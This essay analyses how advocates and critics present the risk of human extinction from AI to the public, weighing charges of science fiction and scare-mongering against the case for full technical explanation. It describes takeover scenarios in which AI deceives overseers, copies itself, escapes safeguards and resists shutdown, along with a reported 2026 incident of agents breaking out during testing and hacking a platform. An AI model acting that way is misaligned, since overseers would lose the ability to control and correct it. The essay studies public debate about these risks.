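# Presenting AI Extinction Risk to the Public: Science Fiction, Scare-Mongering and the Problem of Explanation

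## The warning, the press and the choice advocates face

Since the early 2000s, a small movement of writers and researchers has warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and many of the people who build AI have since joined them. Journalists and critics have often replied that the warning is science fiction or scare-mongering. Whether AI is that dangerous is a large technical dispute. A smaller dispute is about how people who believe in the danger should describe it to those who have never thought about it, and how newspapers should treat that description.

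The fear concerns *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. It doesn't exist yet, but several companies are trying to build it, and nobody has a reliable way to give it the goals its makers intend. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might deceive its overseers, escape their control and kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of doing something else. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% but stressed that the risk from current models is low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He worries about what could happen once AI systems help build their own successors.

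An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This would include a future in which people survive but machines permanently run everything. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people in this debate use the term to mean very different things. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute used the early term *friendly AI* for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for people. *Alignment*, the word that largely replaced it, means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The two are not quite the same, since makers can intend harm.

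*Framing* means selecting and stressing some parts of a subject so that an audience understands it in a particular way. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), from the news site Axios, gives the example of a 10% chance of doom, which inside a laboratory can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Passengers would get off a plane if Boeing's head of safety announced the same 10% risk before take-off.

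### The parties

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is the oldest organisation discussed here. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is typical of the institute's current tone.

Discussion of the subject was calmer at universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024, and Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A commenter on *An onion strategy for AGI discussion*, a blog post about how to present such dangers, had spoken for both centres. The commenter describes comparing the centres' work to an insurance policy to avoid seeming like a fear-monger to British officials.

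The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, organises open letters and now also grades AI companies. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that the institute's Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the best overall mark, a C+, but gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety. Both companies are in the odd position of issuing warnings about the technology they build. Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk.

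The critics have little in common. Lambert thinks AI carries serious dangers but that extinction is not one of them. The science writer Philip Ball considers the extinction risk a myth that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little to support them. Journalists both report the warnings and judge them, sometimes in the same article. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted three Anthropic researchers and included a note to readers that called such vague warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members of Congress to pay attention to them.

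### From futurist circles to the front page

In the 2000s, the people arguing about AI extinction risk were mostly futurists on mailing lists and blogs. The subject reached a wider public in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". Early in 2015, Hawking and Musk both signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute on making AI safe and beneficial. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gathered signatures for a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues record that the president of the European Commission repeated it to the European Parliament that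 September. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X about colleagues who believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, and by the middle of the month the subject was on the cover of *TIME*.

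### The dilemma as an argument

Advocates of the warning have long felt caught between being brief and being believed. Written out, the problem looks like this:

1. A warning without a mechanism, that is, without an account of how AI would come to kill people, looks to most audiences like bare assertion or an attempt to frighten.
2. A mechanism takes space to explain, and it rests on premises that most people have never met.
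3. News reports rarely have that space.
4. A concrete scenario makes the mechanism vivid in few words, but it resembles a film.
5. Audiences give less credence to a warning that resembles a film.
6. So whatever an advocate does to win attention seems to cost credibility, and whatever wins credibility seems to cost attention.

The conclusion does not follow without the premises about news space and the penalty for resembling a film, though these are easy to leave unstated. Every premise is an empirical claim about audiences, explanations or newsrooms, so researchers can test them all without first settling whether AI is dangerous.

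Coxon's post is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that bare warnings look like fear. The *Fortune* reporter Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, found the post vague and without proof, and quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". But both wanted documents that showed negligence at the companies, and Forlini also wanted something for the public to do. An account of how a superintelligence might seize control would have supplied neither. Reporters are also a poor sample of the public, since asking for documents is their job. Senator Ted Cruz reacted differently and called the risk "scary as hell", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Finding out how ordinary readers respond would require giving one group the bare warning and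 another group a warning with reasons, then comparing their reactions.

The claim about length is better supported. To follow the usual mechanism, a reader has to accept that great intelligence does not bring good goals with it, that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and gather resources, and that AI may soon speed up its own improvement. Miotti (2025), in *THE AI BAN WE NEED*, gives a short version in about two sentences, saying that no one knows how to control AI far more competent than any human, that companies are getting close to building it, and that leading scientists therefore warn of extinction. But a doubter will ask at once why nobody could switch it off, and answering that takes much longer. Lambert, a sceptic, also needs a long essay to make his reply, which depends on how much human bottlenecks and the uneven abilities of AI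 would slow a system that works on its own improvement. Yet a commenter under *An onion strategy for AGI discussion* pointed out that the general public mostly meets these ideas through reporters who write fewer than a thousand words or make short broadcast segments. Researchers could measure how many words a reader needs before being able to repeat the argument correctly.

In the loss-of-control scenario, as Axios summarises it, a machine lies to the people in charge of it, copies itself, slips past its safeguards and fights off anyone who tries to turn it off. Several films have roughly this plot, and advocates refer to such films themselves. The onion-strategy post mocks a euphemism from the technical literature by having the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* say it. The effect of this resemblance on belief is much less clear. The dilemma depends on the resemblance making people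 less likely to believe the warning. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, assumes instead that the industry has capitalised on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, so that audiences are ready to believe. If Ball is right about most people, the fifth line of the argument is false and a vivid scenario does little to reduce belief in an advocate's warning, whether or not the scenario is honest.

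Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion holds only while the speaker and the state of the world stay the same. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg thinks the message was much the same each time and the audience had changed, largely because most Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. But Leike's complaint, that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", was much milder than Coxon's, so bluntness may explain some of the difference. Sharma's post, however, was also strongly worded, saying that the world was in peril, and few people noticed it.

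Forlini also attributes the reach of Coxon's post partly to the Hugging Face break-in. Citing a real incident is an option the dilemma leaves out. An incident is concrete and quick to describe, and it can illustrate some of the risk without sounding like science fiction. But a hacked website is far from human extinction, so advocates still have to explain the mechanism that connects the two.

Authority can also replace explanation. Axios's reporters argued that it would be reckless to ignore the researchers, who see models not yet open to the public. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this question. A study could also measure which of these views an audience takes, but not which it ought to take.

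Some advocates give the full explanation despite its length, while others soften the message for general audiences. Coxon says that many executives soften it in the press while expressing fear in private. Coxon and Hubinger chose to be blunt. An experiment could show which of these approaches persuades more people, but not whether an advocate may honestly use the most persuasive version, or how much misunderstanding is acceptable in exchange for attention.

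### Three charges that critics run together

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Bode (2026) says within a few paragraphs that the September warnings were untrue, that they were a "work of fiction", and that they served the technology industry by exaggerating its products and distracting the public. These are separate charges that need different kinds of evidence.

Lambert makes a careful version of the factual claim that the warning is false, putting the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. By contrast, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe. The survey shows that the belief had spread well beyond a small movement, but a count of opinions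 is weak evidence about an event with no precedent. Bareis and colleagues say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, accepts much the same uncertainty and finds it alarming, judging by the title *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Parts of the case can be checked now, though, such as whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

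A critic who makes this charge also has to address the actual claim. Hubinger and Coxon warned about systems that companies have not yet built, and their warning does not depend on machines being able to feel anything. Bode instead rebuts the idea that software has become sentient and is contemplating murder.

The warning often does resemble science fiction, but a true warning can too, so the resemblance alone does not show whether the warning is true. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models that can detect when they are being tested used to be science fiction and are now "just a daily fact" of the work. The resemblance is evidence against the warning only if people believe it because of the stories and would not have reached the same conclusion from the technology alone. Ball's argument about cultural history gives some support to that explanation, but a critic would have to show that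 it holds for each speaker.

The charge that people spread the warning to frighten is a claim about motive, so the relevant evidence is about money and conduct. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate in order to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them, and many people read Hubinger's post as marketing in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026) makes the same charge against TIME, accusing it of hiding funding ties behind an alarmist cover. Coxon left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, which counts against a financial motive, although he kept his stake in OpenAI.

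Lambert's position shows that a person can accept one of these charges and reject another. He rejects the forecast of extinction and thinks the story spread because "fear sells", but he still believes that Coxon meant every word. A company could also profit from a warning that is true. Lennard (2026) makes a further complaint, about priorities, in the title of *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and it could be valid even if the danger were real.

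The word "scare-mongering" blurs these distinctions. It sounds like an accusation about motive, but fear that the evidence justifies is not scare-mongering, even if the speaker gains from it. A critic who uses the word should therefore give an argument about the evidence. An advocate who responds with a long technical explanation may answer that argument without reducing the suspicion about money.

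## The case that the warnings are science fiction and scare-mongering

Critics of the extinction warnings make four independent arguments. They trace the idea to fiction and religion, compare it with earlier technology scares, object that it distracts from the harm AI already does, and ask who profits from it.

### An idea from novels and scripture

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan, writing in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". The Singularity is the predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence or merges with it. In the same passage, quoted in The Dish's blog post *The Singularity* (2008), Horgan borrows the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke, "the rapture for nerds", which refers to the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven at the end of the world. A year later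 Horgan used a harsher phrase, "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science", which Carl Zimmer quotes in Scientific American.

Horgan was attacking a hope, though, and his main target was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who intended to live for hundreds of years and bring his dead father back. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan disputed Kurzweil's claim that engineers could manage the brain's complexity because its design has to fit into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding more complexity, and that the first draft of the human genome had brought little medical benefit in ten years. In Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he argued that nobody will upload a mind until somebody works out how the brain encodes thought. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, from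 a think tank on emerging technologies, presents the religious verdict as a conclusion Horgan drew from this scientific difficulty.

That difficulty hardly weakens the extinction warning. AI companies built today's systems by training them on enormous amounts of data, without decoding the brain, and people can lose control of a machine without first uploading a mind. Horgan's best evidence therefore applies only to Kurzweil, and the label "religious" is the only part of his criticism that also applies to the extinction warning. The two camps did mix socially. Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised, and thought the conference was like a revival meeting.

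*The New York Times* implied that the Singularity deserved respect because accomplished people believed in it. Horgan replied that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists too, and their faith didn't make resurrection more credible. The same reply applies to people who defend warnings of AI extinction by citing lists of eminent signatories, unless the signatories know something relevant.

Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, applies the argument to extinction itself. She follows Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who finds the apocalypse, resurrection and salvation of Jewish and Christian tradition in popular science books, without God. An essay from the Social Science Research Council draws a more exact parallel: in the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, upheaval precedes the machine paradise,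 much as it precedes the new Eden in many religious texts. Horváthová adds stories of rebellious creations, from the Golem to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and points out that technologists know science fiction well. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, named the assistant he built for his home after the one in *Iron Man*.

The argument is that the extinction scenario has the plot of these older stories, so people who grew up with them find it easy to believe and would believe it whether or not it was true. If so, widespread fear of AI is poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

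An argument from origins can't show more than that. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring shape of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. A critic still has to find the fault in the reasoning about goals and control. The argument's premises are also weak in places. Horváthová mentions that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, helped Arthur C. Clarke devise the computer in *2001*, so some of the likeness may come from storytellers borrowing researchers' ideas. And the religious plot fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence built now would kill everyone, including those who put their faith in it.

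A scenario's origin in science fiction casts more doubt on its details than on the underlying claim that AI is dangerous. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, objects to the science-fiction scenarios in newspapers because they are mainly "a vessel for fear" and point to no realistic policy. Yet Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, also thinks that failed alignment is much more likely than a malignant machine to cause a catastrophe, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of confinement. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts the term "artificial intelligence" itself. She writes that researchers coined it in the 1950s partly to appeal to a funding agency, and that technologists who use it in earnest draw on what their audiences know from fiction. That would help people who sell AI at least as much as people who fear it. Goode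 (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, accepts that much of the coverage is sensational, but thinks the public needs evocative stories to engage with such a technical subject.

### One more technology scare

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the warnings with earlier panics. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, but it now holds eight billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19 killed seven million in three years. Lewis concludes that the alarm about AI is the latest in a series of mistaken panics, and that people keep starting them because frightening stories draw larger audiences than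 happy ones.

Lewis's list is less damning than it looks. Seven million is the number of Covid deaths that governments reported, while the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. He also chose only failed predictions. No such list could include a human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it, so the absence of one is very little evidence that extinction is unlikely. He also accepts that a technology can be that dangerous, since he considers nuclear weapons a true existential threat. The record does support starting from a low probability when somebody forecasts doom, and asking what particular evidence should raise it.

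Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, describes one such episode from the spring of 2023 in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. Within days, the debate went from a proposed six-month pause to a *TIME* essay in which Yudkowsky argued that governments should bomb rogue data centres. Weiss-Blatt was already familiar with some of the people involved. Tristan Harris, who now warned about AI, had earlier said that the designers of social media could make two billion people think thoughts they never intended, and according to Weiss-Blatt he offered no evidence for that either.

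Her later essay, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, explains why newsrooms go along with the warnings. A *Guardian* writer reported that his article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as the one on the best outcomes. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gave her a more respectable reason, that journalists don't hold anyone to account by praising a company's AI. The readership figures come from the writers themselves and cover a few articles, but they make it plausible that alarming stories attract more readers. They don't show that the alarm is excessive, because people also read more about real dangers.

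Ball, writing in *The New World* in September 2026, blames interviewers more than headlines. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was his only evidence. Nobody seemed curious either about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, a number Ball thinks has no basis. Ball also objects to reports that the OpenAI model had "gone rogue", because they take the blame off the company. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the usual safeguards were off, that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he asks reporters to separate what Coxon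 knew at first hand from what he was guessing.

Most of this is good advice, and an advocate could accept nearly all of it. Mitchell's account makes the break-in sound less like a film, but it also helps the advocates' case, because a machine does not have to be unstoppable to be dangerous if the people who could stop it are not watching. Ball's question to Hubinger also deserves an answer.

However, a critic who says that coverage *inflates* a threat needs some idea of the threat's true size. Lewis calls the threat nonsense and then discusses why people believe in it. Weiss-Blatt says that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" but does not list the holes, and adds that the validity of the claims hardly matters at this point, although the charge of panic depends heavily on it. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, comes closer to an independent reason for doubt. He recalls that Bill Gates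 said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and that Elon Musk once promised a man on Mars within ten years. That record is a reason to discount the industry's forecasts, both alarming and optimistic, but it is a weaker reason to doubt people outside the industry who have made no such promises.

### Harm now and harm later

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They called the warnings fearmongering narratives and likened them to a magician's sleight of hand. The argument depends on the premises that reporters, legislators and funders have limited time and money, that talk of extinction uses up some of both, and that these would otherwise go to people whom AI is already hurting.

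The present harms that concern these critics are easy to document. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker lists discrimination by biased algorithms, AI-generated images of child abuse, exploited workers in poorer countries and misinformation at elections. She also makes the good point that most people in the technology industry, where many of the warnings come from, will never have to fear that a sexist or racist algorithm will refuse them a loan, a job or parole. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and turn to the problems of the present. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It questions whether extinction from AI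 was as pressing as nuclear war, which the war in Ukraine had made an imminent threat, or catastrophic climate change, which had very likely begun.

The argument assumes that attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other, which is doubtful. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, August 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. This is plausible for regulation, since an agency that can inspect a hiring algorithm already has some of the staff and legal powers it would need to inspect a more dangerous system. It is less plausible for a front page, where one story displaces another. Researchers have since tested by experiment how far readers' concern shifts from one harm to the other.

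The philosopher Huw Price wrote the fullest reply to *Nature*. His article, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), starts from the safety-engineering rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Simple arithmetic, which is not in the article, shows why. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *d*. It is worth taking when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, so as *L* grows, a smaller *d* is enough.

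Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned his managers that the seals could fail and people could die. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. One NASA official said he was appalled, another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers Richard Feynman consulted for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

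From this Price draws a point about the burden of proof. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom he quotes, observes that emergency rooms accept a great many false alarms in order to miss very few heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones. If wrongly dismissing a danger could cost eight billion lives, Price argues, then the person who wants to dismiss it has far more to prove than the person who wants to look into it. *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be that certain. As a rough upper limit on acceptable risk he suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. (It is an awkward yardstick. Airlines can count flights, but nobody has said what would count as one flight of AI.)

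Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He replies that the *Challenger* estimates weren't based on large trials either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. The arithmetic does have this problem, since a 1-in-100 chance of losing seven astronauts gives the same average number of deaths as a chance of about 1 in 114 billion of losing everyone on Earth. Price replies that the objection does not apply here, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

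That reply relies on the disputed numbers. If Ball is right that Hubinger's 10% has no basis, the size of the figure doesn't answer the mugger objection. Price would say that experts deserve a hearing even when their estimates are rough, which is reasonable. But the *Challenger* engineers specialized in the part that failed, and Price admits that the link between AI researchers and a machine nobody has built is much less direct.

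Price does not claim to show that the danger is real. His low bar means that an institution such as *Nature* should take the possibility seriously, but it does not determine how much of a limited budget should go to preventing it. That depends on *d*, how much a given precaution would reduce the risk. A person could think extinction quite likely and still believe that no proposed precaution would reduce the risk much. A precaution can also create dangers of its own. Weiss-Blatt notes that Yudkowsky ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and by Price's own rule a policy that might make nuclear war more likely has to meet a very high standard. Boisjoly took his warning to the people who could stop the launch, and Price's principle does not settle whether the public should hear a similar warning, or in what tone.

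### Who gains from the fear

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings are part of the sales pitch for AI, "intentional or not". He reasons that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it can handle your work emails. He accepts that the risks may be real.

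Many others have made a similar argument with less care about intention. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads insiders' warnings as claims that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) says that stories of disaster generate press and impress investors. Jones uses the word *criti-hype* for criticism so exaggerated that it advertises its target. Techdirt's history of the idea includes the journalist Joseph Bernstein's observation that alarm about disinformation was good for Facebook, because advertisers would love a machine that could persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt saw the same effect in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "lights out for all of us".

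Ball, writing in *Prospect*, takes the argument beyond money. He thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who make things the rest of us can't understand, so the public now defers to them about the dangers as well as the benefits. The companies seem to believe the myth themselves. Ball therefore thinks it is more important to dispute the framing than anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

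Many of the people giving the warning, however, have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, a university professor in Montreal and the most-cited researcher alive, told a columnist quoted in *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) that he had trouble sleeping for fear that an AI would design a lethal pathogen. Stuart Russell, another leading voice, teaches at Berkeley. Yudkowsky's institute dates from 2000, when there was hardly an industry to promote. If these people are wrong, a wish to raise the share price of OpenAI or Anthropic is a poor explanation for their mistake.

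It is a weaker reply to Ball, since a retired scientist can be vain about the power of his invention without drawing a salary from it. It barely addresses Serazio's argument, which is about the effect of the warnings and does not require anyone to be insincere. His claim needs evidence about buyers and investors, and the evidence he gives is mixed. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes show it organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. Companies pay for and control these messages, and they use them to sell convenience. Perhaps the warnings appeal to investors rather than households, but Serazio would have to show that investors respond to them. The warnings of September 2026 also count against his claim, because they came just after Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and helped to give the idea of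 a ban an audience, which is publicity that few products gain from.

Critics also disagree about what the industry wants. *Nature* said that the image of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulating technology firms. The businessman Lewis Liu, whom Horváthová quotes, thinks that AI companies want regulation so long as they get to write it. He says they shout "fire" in an empty theatre and then turn up with the fire engine. A company might want to avoid regulation or to write it, or might want both at different times. But if critics count every stance on regulation as proof of self-interest, they can't use a company's stance to tell whether its warning is cynical or honest.

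*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* proposes a better test, judging industry leaders by their conduct. It argues that if they believe their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the danger is that close. A leader who fears only later systems, or who expects a less careful rival to carry on, can answer it, though that answer is convenient for them.

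Weiss-Blatt is mainly suspicious of a different group. In Freethink she describes two overlapping movements, *rationality* and *effective altruism*. Rationality grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, and aims to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. She names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the movements' largest funders and says that reporters rarely mention them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has boasted that its ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, several executives who issue the same warning are not independent sources for it. But Weiss-Blatt also says that these movements want to pause or stop AI development "by any means necessary", which is hard to reconcile with the theory that their warning is an advertisement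 for it.

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the work. A reporter can name the speaker's employer, any shares the speaker holds and when they can be sold, the main donors behind an organisation, and membership of a movement where relevant. This takes a sentence or two, and the reporter can then turn to the argument. Price regards attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as noise unless they affect the credibility of the advice, and interests like these sometimes do affect it.

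Critics should face the same questions. Butterick discloses that he represents plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits over AI, and Horváthová discloses that she started out opposed to talk about distant AI futures. Weiss-Blatt says that her Freethink essay comes from a forthcoming book. Price helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is relevant when he dismisses questions of motive. Disclosure also has to be accurate. In 2023 Weiss-Blatt called Musk by far the biggest donor to the Future of Life Institute, based on a 2021 budget of four million euros. In her later essay, she wrote that the institute had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

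### Taking AI seriously without extinction at the centre

A person can think AI will transform society without treating extinction as the central issue. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain their version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, using a chart with two axes. One is how seriously someone takes AI's power to change the world. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, meaning the laws, professional habits and slow-moving organisations that stand between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology down as the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing institutions from AI take the bottlenecks seriously but underestimate the power.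 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to take both seriously and find that few others do.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They take the same practical approach to danger. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so alignment can be only one defence among several. They consider the most neglected defence to be *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover. These views build on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal", and objected to both utopians and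 those who predict doom for treating AI as something like a separate species.

This position is attractive to journalists because it treats AI as a very big story without a choice between paradise and apocalypse. It is harder to put in a headline, though, and the essay also promotes its writers' new research organisation. The position leaves Price's question open too. A regulator can hold up a drug company that needs its approval, but a machine that had escaped its makers would not seek approval. As with Lambert's argument, much depends on how far AI can improve itself without human help. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test it. They find rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but when they had frontier AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

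## The case for explaining the technical argument in full

In *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), an article for the news site Vox, Kelsey Piper wrote that people who work on AI safety have to start by explaining why AI would be dangerous, while people who warn about nuclear war don't, because the danger of AI is harder to grasp. Some advocates conclude that people will believe the warning about AI only if they can follow how the harm would come about. A full explanation lets readers look for weak steps in the argument themselves. Without one, they have to trust the experts who are afraid, and critics have given reasons not to.

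### An argument that readers had to build

For its first decade the Singularity Institute explained its argument badly. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a human-level AI and had earlier held the title of director of research at the institute, complained about this in an October 2010 essay, which IEET carries. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's central belief that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the belief. If a reader wanted one, he wrote, "one basically has to construct it oneself".

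Goertzel then set out the argument as four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them. The third is that once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it, which he and others call a *hard takeoff*. The fourth is that a hard takeoff will probably produce a system with no regard for people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises, but he found only the first reasonably plausible and had seen no careful argument for the others. He also objected that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely. A commenter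 on his blog had told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a similar experience. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) he wrote that the argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps, and that he had long assumed the fault was his own. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft, agreed with some of the complaints, and conceded that the institute had not answered the rest "in clear argumentative writing". Goertzel and Karnofsky were unusually willing to read, so if they couldn't find the argument, a newspaper reader was unlikely to.

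### The argument in five steps

Many writers have since set the argument out. Most versions contain these steps:

1. AI systems may come to surpass people at planning and at acting in the world.
2. Great intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to protect itself and gain resources.
4. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely, or how to train them into a machine reliably.
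5. People may be unable to correct a mistake once the system is powerful enough.

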